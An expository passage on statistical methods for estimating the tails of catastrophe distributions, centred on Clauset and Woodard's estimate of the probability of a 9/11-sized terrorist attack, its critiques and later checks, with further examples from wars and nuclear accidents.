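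Critics report that this method can set the threshold too high or too low. In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) tested it on data that followed a power law exactly, where the best choice is to keep everything. The method discarded more than a quarter of the data about one time in four, and more than half about one time in twelve. As a result, the typical error in α was about 37 percent larger, and textbook 95 percent intervals missed the true value more than 8 percent of the time. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) reports that, on other simulated data, the method set the threshold well below the point where the power law began, and the subsequent test then wrongly rejected the power law.

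Both findings can be right. If the data follow a power law from the smallest value up, no threshold can be too low. If they bend gradually into a power law, a threshold somewhat below the bend hardly increases the distance between the data and the fit. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman consider a threshold that is slightly too high much less harmful than one that is too low.

Recalculating α over a range of thresholds is a sensible precaution. If α keeps drifting as the threshold rises, the data do not yet follow a power law. The analyst can also bootstrap the whole procedure by drawing many random resamples of the record and choosing a new threshold for each. Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested this in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, using simulated records with a power-law tail above 10 deaths and real terrorism data below it. Intervals meant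 to contain the true α 90 percent of the time did so only 61 percent of the time with the threshold fixed at 10, but about 90 percent of the time when each resample had its own threshold. On data that only approached a power law, the intervals from this second method contained the true α just 78 percent of the time.

### Testing the fit

Anyone can fit a power law to any list of numbers, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman test the fit by comparing the real data with artificial data. They build an artificial record of the same length, drawing tolls above the threshold from the fitted power law and tolls below it from the real record. They then choose a new threshold and estimate α again for the artificial record, and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between that record and its own fit. After about 2,500 repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial records with a larger distance than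 the real record's.

A low p-value is evidence against the power law, which is usually rejected when p is 0.1 or below. If the power law is not refitted to every artificial record, the artificial distances come out too large and poor fits pass the test. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied the test to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, and seven failed, including those for forest fires and Californian earthquakes.

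Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, particularly in a short record. With 100 values or fewer, samples from log-normal and even exponential distributions typically pass too. The test is also weak in the far tail, which matters most for catastrophes. *Powerlaw* (2013), which describes a software package for these fits, notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is insensitive to differences at the extremes of a distribution.

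So the analyst also has to compare the power law with other curves, usually the log-normal and the stretched exponential. The stretched exponential's exceedance probability falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential's but eventually faster than any power law's. For each event above the threshold, the analyst takes the log of its probability density under the power law and subtracts the log of its density under the alternative. The sum of these differences is the log-likelihood ratio. A positive sum favours the power law and a negative one favours the alternative, but only if the sum is large compared with the scatter of the individual differences. A separate p-value measures this, and here a low value means the sign is reliable.

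Very often the likelihood-ratio test can't decide between a power law and a log-normal. It failed to rule out the log-normal in all but one of the 24 data sets. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had earlier rejected a log-normal for terrorism deaths, but the likelihood-ratio test on the tail of the same 9,101 attacks showed no significant difference between the two. Virkar and Clauset (2012), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, measured how many values are needed to reject the wrong distribution when sizes are grouped into bands. About 200 log-normal values were enough to reject the power law, but it took about 20,000 power-law values to reject the log-normal.

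This is also why a straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman plotted 100 values above 15 from a log-normal distribution (the logarithms had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2), and the plot looked roughly straight. A power law fitted to a large sample from that tail would have an α of about 2.03. It would overstate the chance of a larger event by a factor of four at 100 times the threshold, and by a factor of nearly 60 at 1,000 times the threshold. A sample of 100 events would rarely include any large enough to reveal the difference. When the test can't distinguish between the curves, it is safer to carry every surviving curve through to the final estimate, as Clauset and Woodard do.

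### The extreme-value route

Insurers and hydrologists usually fit a slightly more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. Its appeal is a theorem: for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a threshold come closer and closer to this one form as the threshold rises. The chance that an event above the threshold u exceeds it by more than w is

$$P(X-u > w \mid X > u) = \left(1+\frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

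where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, sets how heavy the tail is. When w is very large, the 1 in the bracket hardly matters and the probability falls as w to the power −1/ξ. Under a power law it falls with exponent α − 1. The two tails therefore match when

$$\xi = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}.$$

An α of 2.4 corresponds to a ξ of 0.71. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, and the variance is infinite when ξ is ½ or more. If σ equals ξu, the formula is exactly a power law. Otherwise the curve bends near the threshold and straightens further out, so it can describe data that a pure power law does not fit. Estimating ξ also tests for a heavy tail, because a ξ of zero gives an exponential tail and a negative ξ gives a hard upper limit.

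Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to 565 wars and mass killings over two thousand years. They set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which left 331 events, and estimated ξ at 1.50 ± 0.12, equivalent to an α of 1.67. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman used the other method on the wars of 1816 to 1980 and estimated α at 1.7 ± 0.2. Cirillo and Taleb's more flexible model estimates ξ less precisely than a pure power law, which would have an error of only 0.08 when fitted to 331 events.

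A ξ of 1.5 implies an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by stretching the scale of death tolls so that the world population, 7.2 billion, maps to infinity. They fit the generalized Pareto distribution on the stretched scale and then convert back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, the resulting "shadow mean" was 37 million deaths, about twice the recorded average.

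Choosing the threshold is just as difficult here. If the distribution holds above one threshold, it holds above every higher one with the same ξ, so an estimate of ξ that keeps changing as the threshold rises is again a warning sign. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) finds that relying on a single threshold misstates the uncertainty, and includes uncertainty about the threshold in the final estimate.

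### How many events are enough

Only events above the threshold count towards n. In the worldwide terrorism data, 547 of the 9,101 attacks did. The table shows how the standard error affects estimates for a catastrophe, defined here as an attack at least as deadly as the one on New York. It assumes a true α of 2.4, a known threshold of 10 deaths and a tail that follows the power law exactly.

| Tail events | Standard error of α | α within two standard errors | Chance that one attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 |
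|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.5 to 3.3 | 1 in 18 to 1 in 375,000 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1 in 540 to 1 in 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 4,300 |

Ten events are too few to tell whether the mean or the variance is finite. A hundred are enough to answer both questions, but the chance of a catastrophe remains uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

The simple error formula also understates the error in small samples. With ten events and a true α of 2.4, it gives a standard deviation of 0.44, while the exact theory gives 0.55. The estimates are also too high, averaging 2.56. Overestimating α makes the tail look too light, so this bias tends to make very short records understate the risk. As rules of thumb, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman suggest at least 50 tail events for estimating α and about 1,000 for locating the threshold reliably.

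### Missing, rounded and graded tolls

Events missing from below the threshold don't affect α, because the formula never uses them. Events missing from above it bias α unless the reason they are missing is unrelated to their size. Small attacks are easier to overlook than large ones, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Removing the attacks that killed 11, 12 and 13 people from the invented list lowers α from 2.26 to 1.97, which changes the mean from finite to infinite. The remedy is to raise the threshold until reporters and compilers could hardly have missed any attack above it.

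Cirillo and Taleb tested whether gaps in their war data would change the fit by randomly deleting up to 10 percent of the events above the threshold, 100,000 times. The fitted ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of the trials. This suggests that the result is robust to random omissions, but the trials don't test what happens if the record misses mainly smaller wars. The high threshold protects better against that.

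Errors in the tolls have little effect on the fit. If every toll is too high by the same proportion, the ratios x/x_min don't change and neither does α. Doubling the deadliest toll in the invented list, from 120 to 240, lowers α by 0.10, a quarter of its standard error. Cirillo and Taleb replaced each war's toll with a random value between the lowest and highest historical estimates (48 and 85 million for the Second World War), and the fit barely changed.

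Rounding distorts the fit more near the threshold, where most of the events are. A toll reported as "about 20" may stand for anything from 15 to 25, a wider range than the half-unit correction covers. Treating each rounded figure as a band works better. Virkar and Clauset adapted the whole procedure to banded data by using the probability that an event falls between the limits of its band, b and b′. For a power law, this probability is proportional to b^(1−α) − b′^(1−α).

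Grouping events into bands loses information, so the estimate of α is less precise. With α = 2.4 and bands that each span a factor of ten, Virkar and Clauset's formula gives a standard error of 2.09/√n, compared with 1.4/√n for exact values. The analyst therefore needs more than twice as many events for the same precision. Of 100 events above the threshold, about 96 would fall in the lowest band, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the other four. Virkar and Clauset also found that estimates of α tend to be too high when few bands contain events.

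Coarse bands can also hide a bad fit. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman firmly rejected a power law for Californian earthquakes using the exact intensities. When Virkar and Clauset sorted the same earthquakes into tenfold bands, the test no longer rejected the power law (p = 0.18), and the estimated α rose from 1.64 to 1.82.

Some records, including some of AI incidents, give severity only as a grade from 1 to 5. If each grade has numerical limits, it is just a band. The scale for tornadoes works this way, since each grade covers a range of wind speeds, and Virkar and Clauset could use it to show that wind speeds don't have a power-law tail. If the grades have only verbal labels such as "serious" and "severe", α can't be estimated at all. Suppose that one in 25 of the events at grade 3 or above reaches grade 4. What that implies about the tail depends entirely on how much worse each grade is than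 the one below:

| Harm at each grade, relative to the one below | Implied α |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.6 |
| 10 times | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 1.7 |

The same counts fit both a tail so light that catastrophes hardly matter and one so heavy that the mean is infinite. Collecting more graded incidents would make the figure of one in 25 more precise but would not help to choose between the rows.

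## Estimating the probability of an attack as large as 9/11

A fitted tail gives the chance that a single attack reaches a given size, but the chance of at least one such attack over a period also depends on how many attacks there are. Clauset and Woodard estimated this second chance for the whole world from 1968 to 2007, a period with 13,274 deadly attacks in their database. They defined a catastrophe as an attack that killed at least 2,749 people, the 9/11 toll in New York. The next deadliest attack killed about 500, so the estimate extends the fitted curve to more than five times the size of any other attack in the data.

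### The estimate by hand

Of the 13,274 attacks, 994 killed at least 10 people, and the power law fitted to those has an α of 2.4 ± 0.1. The chance that any one of the 994 would kill at least 2,749 people is

$$\left(\frac{2749}{10}\right)^{-1.4} \approx 0.000385.$$

Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38, the average number of catastrophes in a record of this length. If the attacks are independent, the chance of no catastrophe is very close to e^−0.38, so the chance of at least one is

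$$1 - e^{-0.38} \approx 0.32.$$

Small changes in α make a large difference:

| α | Average number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.18 | 69% |
| 2.3 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 2.6 | 0.12 | 12% |

The estimate also depends on the threshold, the number of deaths at which the power law starts. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, estimated a 23 percent chance of an attack as large as 9/11 between 1968 and 2006. Clauset's blog post *What is the probability of a 9/11-size terrorist attack?* (2011) explains that JASON applied the power law to every deadly attack, starting at one death. Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with more accurate inputs and got 18 percent. But a power law that starts at one death predicts that 4.0 percent of attacks kill 10 or more, when 7.5 percent did. Starting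 it at 10 deaths corrects this and raises the estimate to 32 percent.

Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack before fitting so that it would not affect the estimate of its own probability. The removal hardly matters because the tail contains so many other attacks. Including it would lower α from 2.40 to about 2.39 and raise the estimated probability from 32 to 33 percent.

### Resampling the record

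The hand calculation treats α as known. To include the uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap:

1. Draw 13,274 attacks at random from the record without 9/11, allowing repeats.
2. Fit the tail to this resample, and count the attacks above the threshold.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one of that many attacks, plus one for the attack removed, would kill 2,749 or more.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results. The middle 90 percent of them give the interval.

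They did this for a power law with the threshold fixed at 10, a power law with a new threshold in each resample, and two other curves that the data could not rule out.

| Curve | Chance of at least one catastrophe, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
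| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The widest interval comes from letting the threshold vary, because some resamples give a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths and a much heavier tail. Each interval is also calculated on the assumption that its curve is the right one. The log-normal and the power law fit the recorded attacks about equally well, but their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ by a factor of three.

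Clauset and Woodard tested the method on artificial power-law data, for which they knew the true probability. With 100 events or more, the estimates were typically a few percent off. But the intervals for the probability of a catastrophe can be too narrow, like those for α. In two of the six simulations that Cui, Rohe and Zhang ran for their published reply, the 90 percent intervals contained the true probability only 64 and 71 percent of the time. The 71 percent figure came from data that only approached a power law, where the method tended to choose too heavy a tail.

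The same method gives a higher but even less certain estimate with the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007. The estimated chance is 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. The power law fails the goodness-of-fit test on this data. Clauset and Woodard think this may be because so many of the death tolls are round numbers.

### Different kinds of attack

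Clauset and colleagues had already found that the power-law pattern held for injuries as well as deaths, for different weapons, and for richer and poorer countries. The exponents differed, however, so the chance of a catastrophe does too. Clauset and Woodard estimated it separately for several groups:

| Attacks used | Chance of at least one catastrophe | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1998, mostly international | 48% | 31–61% |
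| In OECD (mostly rich) countries, threshold chosen each time | 3% | 1–5% |
| In OECD countries, threshold of 10 | 23% | 4–50% |
| Explosives | 37% | 17–77% |
| Fire | 14% | 1–34% |
| Firearms | 12% | 2–32% |
| Other or unknown weapons | 6% | 0–24% |
| Chemical or biological weapons | 2% | 0–9% |
| Knives | 1% | 0–2% |
| Any weapon, with a separate curve for each | 56% | 34–84% |

The figure for attacks before 1998 is the most useful check because the fit uses no data from 9/11 or later. An analyst with only those earlier data would have found a very heavy tail (α = 1.92) and would not have thought an attack as large as 9/11 far-fetched. But the check can't show whether the risk changed over time. The database covered mainly international attacks until 1998 and added domestic ones afterwards, so the earlier attacks differ in type as well as date.

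Some of these figures also conflict. The estimated chance of a catastrophe is 35 percent for all attacks and 48 percent for the mostly international group, but the chance of any catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of an international one. Clauset and Woodard note that the intervals overlap, and they trust the full data most. Fitting each weapon separately raises the overall figure to 56 percent, so pooling different kinds of attack changes the estimate by about 20 percentage points.

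The main estimates cover the whole world, and none of the estimates is specific to the United States. Multiplying the worldwide figures by the US share of attacks would give a US probability only if deaths per attack followed the same distribution in the US as worldwide. The estimates for OECD countries differ by a factor of eight depending on the threshold, which suggests how uncertain a national figure would be.

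Attacks like 9/11 account for most of the US risk if their probability is above the break-even point of about 1 in 350 a year. Spread evenly over 40 years, the worldwide estimates of 11 to 35 percent equal between 1 in 340 and 1 in 94 a year. If a third of that risk fell on the United States, the US range would be about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 280. That range includes the break-even point, so the estimates are too uncertain to show whether attacks like 9/11 account for most of the US risk.

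### What "not an outlier" means

Clauset and Woodard call an event statistically unlikely if its estimated chance is below about 1 percent. Every estimate in their main analysis is well above that, so they conclude that the size of 9/11 was not an outlier.

The reasoning is sound if the fitted curve is right. In that case, the chance calculated this way for the largest attack in a record is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Only one record in a hundred would give a figure below 1 percent, so figures of 11 to 35 percent are unremarkable. This test compares 9/11 with what we would expect from a heavy tail, whereas Cato's rule compares it with a typical attack.

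The 9/11 attack was not an outlier, but it was still unlikely by these estimates. Even the highest of the four main estimates leaves a 65 percent chance that no attack that large would have happened in those 40 years. The estimates also don't imply that anyone could have predicted when or where it would happen.

The fact that a single curve fits both large and small attacks is also weak evidence that they have the same causes. Clauset and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect severe attacks to need "qualitatively different explanations". The fit is consistent with that view, but one giant attack can't confirm it, because the record could look the same if a separate process produced one such attack every few decades.

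### Does the curve bend before 2,749 deaths?

The statistics journal published six replies alongside the paper, including the one by Cui, Rohe and Zhang. The editors chose the paper for discussion at a conference in Montreal because its question mattered to policy and to the public (Paddock 2013, *Editorial*). The most damaging criticism was that the largest attacks might not follow the same curve as those that kill 10 or 20 people.

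Reich and Porter refitted the data, without 9/11, using the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance of a catastrophe fell sharply as they raised the threshold:

| Threshold | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of a catastrophe (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 9% (3–18%) |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% (0–7%) |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 (0–0.2%) |

A power law with an α of 2.4 would have a ξ of 0.71 at every threshold. Here ξ keeps falling as the threshold rises, which suggests that the tail gets lighter among the deadliest attacks. Reich and Porter compare this to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the data but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. They ask whether all 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11.

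Mohler found a similar bend in attacks with explosives. Letting the power law change slope at 80 deaths cut the estimated chance of an explosives attack as large as 9/11 from 37 to about 4 percent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method of choosing a threshold can easily miss such a bend. On a curve with α = 2.4, only about 5 percent of attacks above 10 deaths kill more than 80, so even if the curve overstated their number by half, the gap between the curve and the data would be less than 3 percentage points. However, Mohler chose the 80-death cutoff by eye and concedes that the 43 attacks above it may be too few for a reliable fit. The evidence for the bend was also modest (p = 0.07).

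Schoenberg suggests another candidate, the tapered Pareto distribution, which starts as a power law but eventually falls off exponentially. It fits some earthquake records slightly better than a pure power law, and Schoenberg thinks 9/11 might be an outlier under it.

In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) respond with two reasons to prefer the power law. It is the only one of these curves with published mechanisms that could explain the sizes of terrorist attacks. It is also simple, so it is less likely to overfit when a high threshold leaves few events. They add that there is no clear statistical way to compare models fitted above different thresholds, because each threshold leaves a different set of data.

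The point about overfitting is a good one, because with 33 attacks the interval for ξ runs from −0.45 to 0.25, which allows anything from a hard upper limit to a fairly heavy tail. The argument from mechanisms is weaker, since Clauset and Woodard accept that researchers still disagree about which mechanism, if any, is correct. Neither argument shows that the curve stays straight between 500 and 2,749 deaths, where there are no other attacks to check it against.

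But Reich and Porter's result isn't reassuring either. An attack on this scale did happen, so if a curve gives it almost no chance, the curve most likely leaves out whatever produced it. A figure near zero is then a poor guide to the risk of another. Someone who accepts their fit should conclude that the smaller attacks can't be used to estimate the risk, rather than that the risk is negligible.

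### Clusters and changing conditions

Several commenters objected to treating the attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Schoenberg compares terrorism to earthquakes, which cluster, and points out that sizes can follow a power law whether or not the events are independent.

Clustering in size would change the historical estimate, but clustering in time alone wouldn't, because the calculation uses the number of attacks and not their dates. If catastrophic attacks always came in pairs, an average of 0.38 attacks per record would mean 0.19 pairs, and the chance of at least one catastrophic attack would fall from 32 to 17 percent. The intervals would also be too narrow, since related attacks provide less information than independent ones. In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard say a more detailed model could include such correlations, but they did not build one.

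Changing conditions are harder to deal with. Gill says the assumption of one unchanging process is "clearly not the case empirically". Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined greatly after groups such as the Provisional IRA faded, while terrorism emerged in Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse. Gill suspects that the two clusters of thresholds in the bootstrap, around 4 or 5 deaths and around 9 or 10, reflect different eras of terrorism. Clauset and Woodard suggest another explanation, that combining several types of local attack bends the curve slightly.

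The number of attacks changed even more. The database has 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Attacks before 1998 make up 12 percent of the record, and there were about 400 a year from 1998 to 2002, so only about 3,600 of the 13,274 had happened by the end of 2002. At the hand calculation's rate of 2.9 catastrophes per 100,000 deadly attacks, the chance of at least one by then was about 10 percent, compared with 32 percent for the full record. Much of the published probability therefore comes from attacks after 9/11. The 10 percent is probably too low, because the database left out most domestic attacks before 1998, but the estimate still depends heavily on the period used.

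Efforts to prevent attacks also complicate the estimates. Gill notes that the databases contain mostly attacks that took place, not those that terrorists cancelled or changed. Clauset and Woodard accept that their estimates assume prevention continues as it has in the past. A government that relaxed its security measures because the estimated risk was low could therefore make the estimate wrong.

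White warns that an 11 to 35 percent chance over 40 years sounds ominous, while the equivalent daily chance of roughly 1 in 100,000 sounds harmless. White thinks neither way of stating the risk is useful.

### The worst day in each half-year

Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, used a different method that allows the risk to change. They added up the deaths from terrorism on each day from January 1968 to January 2006 and kept only the worst day in each half-year, which left 76 values. Extreme-value theory gives a standard form for the distribution of such maxima:

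$$P(\text{worst day} \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\frac{\xi(x-\mu)}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here μ sets the location of the distribution, σ its spread and ξ the heaviness of its tail. Assuming all three were constant over time, Mohtadi and Murshid estimated μ at 25 deaths, σ at 32 and ξ at 0.99, which corresponds to an α of about 2.0. Those values imply a 2.2 percent chance each year of a day with at least 2,749 deaths, or a 57 percent chance over the 38 years. This probability is well above Clauset and Woodard's estimates, but the 76 values used to estimate it include 9/11.

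Mohtadi and Murshid reject this constant model because letting μ rise over time fits the data significantly better. They also find that the spread and the weight of the tail increased after 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution and the siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. They think an attack like 9/11 was unforeseeable in the 1960s but had become much less implausible by 2001.

Allowing for change over time makes the answer less certain. Across Mohtadi and Murshid's models, the yearly chance of a day with 1,000 deaths ranges from 0 to 24 percent, and of a day with 10,000 deaths from 0 to 6 percent. Much of the spread comes from whether they analysed the death tolls or their logarithms. The raw tolls gave a heavy tail and weak trends, while the logarithms gave a bounded tail and stronger trends. They think the truth lies between these results, and consider 5,000 to 10,000 deaths in a day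 a credible worst case. Two years earlier, in *Analyzing Catastrophic Terrorist Events with Applications to the Food Industry* (2007), they had written that an attack as deadly as 9/11 was "not expected any time soon".

Their results do support Clauset and Woodard on the rough size of the risk. Three models fitted to the raw tolls without 9/11 put the yearly chance of a 5,000-death day at about 2 percent. Clauset and Woodard give roughly 2,000 deadly attacks a year for 2007. With about 8 percent of those killing 10 or more people, a power law with α = 2.4 gives a 2.7 percent yearly chance of a single 5,000-death attack. The two teams used different methods but the same database, so any errors in it would affect both estimates.

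Mohtadi and Murshid could not make an estimate for North America, because it had too few incidents and most of them killed nobody. They conclude that nobody could have predicted an attack on the scale of 9/11 from US history before 2001.

### When the tail has to stop

All the power-law estimates allow a small chance of impossible death tolls. The stretched scale that *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* uses for wars avoids this problem. Cirillo and Taleb replace each death toll y, scaled to today's population, with

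$$\varphi(y) = L - H\ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right),$$

where L is the smallest toll they include and H is the world population of 7.2 billion. The formula hardly changes ordinary wars, since 100 million deaths become 100.7 million. But half the population becomes about 5 billion. After fitting the tail on this scale, Cirillo and Taleb convert back to real deaths with a formula for the shadow mean:

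$$L + (H-L)\,e^{c}\,c^{1/\xi}\,\Gamma\!\left(1-\frac{1}{\xi},\,c\right) \qquad \text{with} \qquad c = \frac{\sigma}{\xi H}$$

Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard statistical software can calculate. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, putting the published ξ of 1.59 and σ of 497,000 into the formula gives a shadow mean of about 30.5 million, not the reported 36.9 million. Both are well above the recorded average of 17.7 million. The ratio of the reported shadow mean to the recorded average ranges from 1.9 to 2.9 depending on the threshold, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* later put it at three or more.

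The shadow mean is a better guide than the recorded average if the tail continues until everyone is dead. Cirillo and Taleb show that raising the ceiling H to 9 billion deaths makes little difference. Lowering it matters much more, since with the same ξ and σ and a ceiling of 2 billion, the formula gives about 19 million deaths, close to the recorded average. No conflict in their data killed more than 19 percent of the people alive at the time, so we can't tell from the data which ceiling is right.

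Mohler raises the question of whether there is a limit to how many people a terrorist attack can kill by calculating how deadly the worst attack in the record could have been. With 994 attacks and an α of 2.4, there is a 5 percent chance that the worst one kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1 percent chance that it kills more than about 37,000. Mohler doubts that an attack with knives or guns could kill that many people. But a hard limit would not change the estimate for 9/11 much. If no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, the hand calculation would give 27 percent instead of 32 percent, and a limit of 100,000 would barely change it. A gradual bend that begins below 2,749 deaths, like the one Reich and Porter found, would lower the estimate far more.

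## Checking tail estimates against later events and other records

Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast in 2012 that can now be checked. They estimated the chance that at least one attack worldwide would kill 2,749 or more people between 2012 and 2021. They put 9/11 back into the data, refitted their curves, and assumed that 8.3 percent of deadly attacks would kill at least 10 people, the average for 1998–2007. They couldn't know how many attacks there would be, so they made separate estimates for 400 deadly attacks a year (the level of 1998–2002), 2,000 (the level of 2007) and 10,000.

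| Curve | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

### What happened from 2012 to 2021

No attack reached the threshold. The deadliest came in June 2014, when Islamic State fighters killed as many as 1,700 captured Iraqi cadets and soldiers from Camp Speicher, near Tikrit. Some compilers treat this as a massacre of prisoners of war rather than a terrorist attack. According to the news site CounterVortex, the US State Department, in its report for 2014, called the killing of 670 prisoners in Mosul, also in June 2014, the deadliest attack since 9/11. Johnston's private list of the worst attacks in history, last updated in 2024, includes neither massacre.

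The number of deadly attacks is harder to establish. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from the University of Maryland centre that runs the Global Terrorism Database, reports nearly 17,000 attacks for 2014, the peak year, and 8,473 for 2019. These totals include attacks that killed nobody. About 39 percent of the database's attacks up to 2007 were deadly. If that share still held from 2014 to 2019, there would have been roughly 3,300 to 6,600 deadly attacks a year, which is between the middle and highest scenarios.

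Changes in record-keeping can look like changes in terrorism. The State Department's worldwide count fell from 10,283 attacks in 2011 to 6,771 in 2012, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Reports on International Terrorism*. But 2012 was also the year START replaced the National Counterterrorism Center as the department's data supplier. Extrapolating from the fall would have predicted a much quieter decade than the one that followed. START also warns that its counts for 2019 may reflect a change in its access to translated sources.

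The forecast did well on moderately large attacks. On 26 occasions in 2014, terrorists killed more than 100 people in one country on one day, according to START figures reported by HSToday, a homeland security news site. For 6,600 deadly attacks, a power law with α = 2.4 predicts about 22 attacks of that size. The comparison is only rough because several attacks in one country on one day count as a single occasion.

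The same curve seems to predict too many attacks with at least 1,000 deaths. Assuming 5,000 deadly attacks a year, it predicts six or seven in the decade. Camp Speicher was one, and Boko Haram's attack on Baga, Nigeria, in January 2015 may have been another. Estimates of the toll at Baga range from 150 to 2,000, and Johnston gives 700 with a question mark. If attacks are independent, the curve implies about a 4 percent chance of two or fewer. Raising α to 2.5, which is within the published margin of error, cuts the prediction to four, and two attacks would then not be surprising.

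Camp Speicher is also evidence against the sharpest bend that critics proposed. Reich and Porter's fit to attacks with more than 100 deaths had a roughly exponential tail, so even one attack on this scale would be surprising. If massacres of prisoners belong in the record, the best curve for the decade probably lies between their fit and a power law with α = 2.4.

### How much a decade without a catastrophe shows

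A 46 percent forecast isn't wrong because the event didn't happen. The absence of a catastrophe is evidence between two curves only to the extent that they gave it different probabilities. In the middle scenario the log-normal gave a quiet decade an 81 percent chance and the power law gave it 54 percent, so the evidence favours the log-normal by

$$\frac{1-0.193}{1-0.461} \approx 1.5 \text{ to } 1.$$

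Someone who began with equal confidence in the two curves should now give the log-normal 60 percent and the power law 40 percent. In the highest scenario, the evidence favors the log-normal by 6.4 to 1, which would raise it to about 86 percent. In the lowest, the ratio is 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence for either curve.

At 5,000 attacks a year, the ratio is a little under 3 to 1. Even this may be too high, because the forecast came from the RAND database and the attack count comes from a second database with a broader definition of terrorism. Clauset and Woodard's estimate from the second database implies a 63 percent chance of a catastrophe in 50,000 attacks, so a decade without one would be unsurprising.

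This kind of evidence builds up slowly. At the middle scenario's rate, it would take eight quiet decades in a row to favour the log-normal by more than 20 to 1, and terrorism is unlikely to stay the same for that long. A single catastrophe would have favoured the power law by 2.4 to 1, which is stronger evidence than a quiet decade provides for the log-normal.

### 7 October 2023

The Hamas-led attack on Israel came after the forecast period but is another test of the curve. It killed 1,195 people, according to Global Terrorism Index figures in ASIS International's *Terrorism Trends Fueled by Sahel Conflicts, Western Lone Actor Attacks*. Counter Terror Business reported that the index's previous edition described it as the largest single terrorist attack since 9/11.

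Attackers struck many places that day, however, including a music festival, army bases and over a dozen villages. The festival attack was the deadliest at any single site, and it killed fewer than 400 people. Under a power law with α = 2.4, about 1 in 810 attacks that kill at least 10 people would kill 1,195 or more, and about 1 in 175 would kill 400 or more. Counting the whole day as one attack therefore makes it nearly five times as surprising as counting each site separately does.

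Neither rule brings the toll to 2,749, so the answer to the original question doesn't change. But the 2,749 threshold covers only New York, so comparing it with all of 7 October means counting one attack by city and the other by country. The records also group attacks differently. START's tally of mass killings combines everything in one country on one day, Johnston combines attacks over several days, and the Global Terrorism Database sometimes divides a death toll equally among several linked entries. Clauset and Woodard had to add such entries back together before fitting their curve.

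A yearly change in deaths can also mean little, because one attack can account for most of it. Worldwide terrorism deaths fell 13 percent in 2024, to 7,555, and Vision of Humanity's *Terrorism is spreading despite a fall in attacks* attributes most of the fall to the absence of another attack like 7 October.

### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry usually estimates risk by listing the ways a plant could fail and assigning a probability to each. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) instead used past accidents. They collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and measured severity in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. They fitted the tail of the severity distribution to accidents above $20 million.

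The distribution of nuclear accident costs changed around 1980, soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Among accidents above the threshold, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. It had fallen off exponentially before 1980, but afterwards it followed a power law with an α between 1.5 and 1.6, so the fitted mean is infinite. (Wheatley and colleagues quote 0.5 to 0.6, in Taleb's convention.) An analyst who fitted only the accidents up to 1979 would have greatly underestimated the chance of disasters as costly as Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

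Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the response to Three Mile Island caused the change. Operators introduced control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and risk models for individual plants, which may have prevented moderate accidents but not the worst ones. Better reporting of small accidents could also explain the lower median, but not the heavier tail, because adding small accidents to a record makes the tail look lighter.

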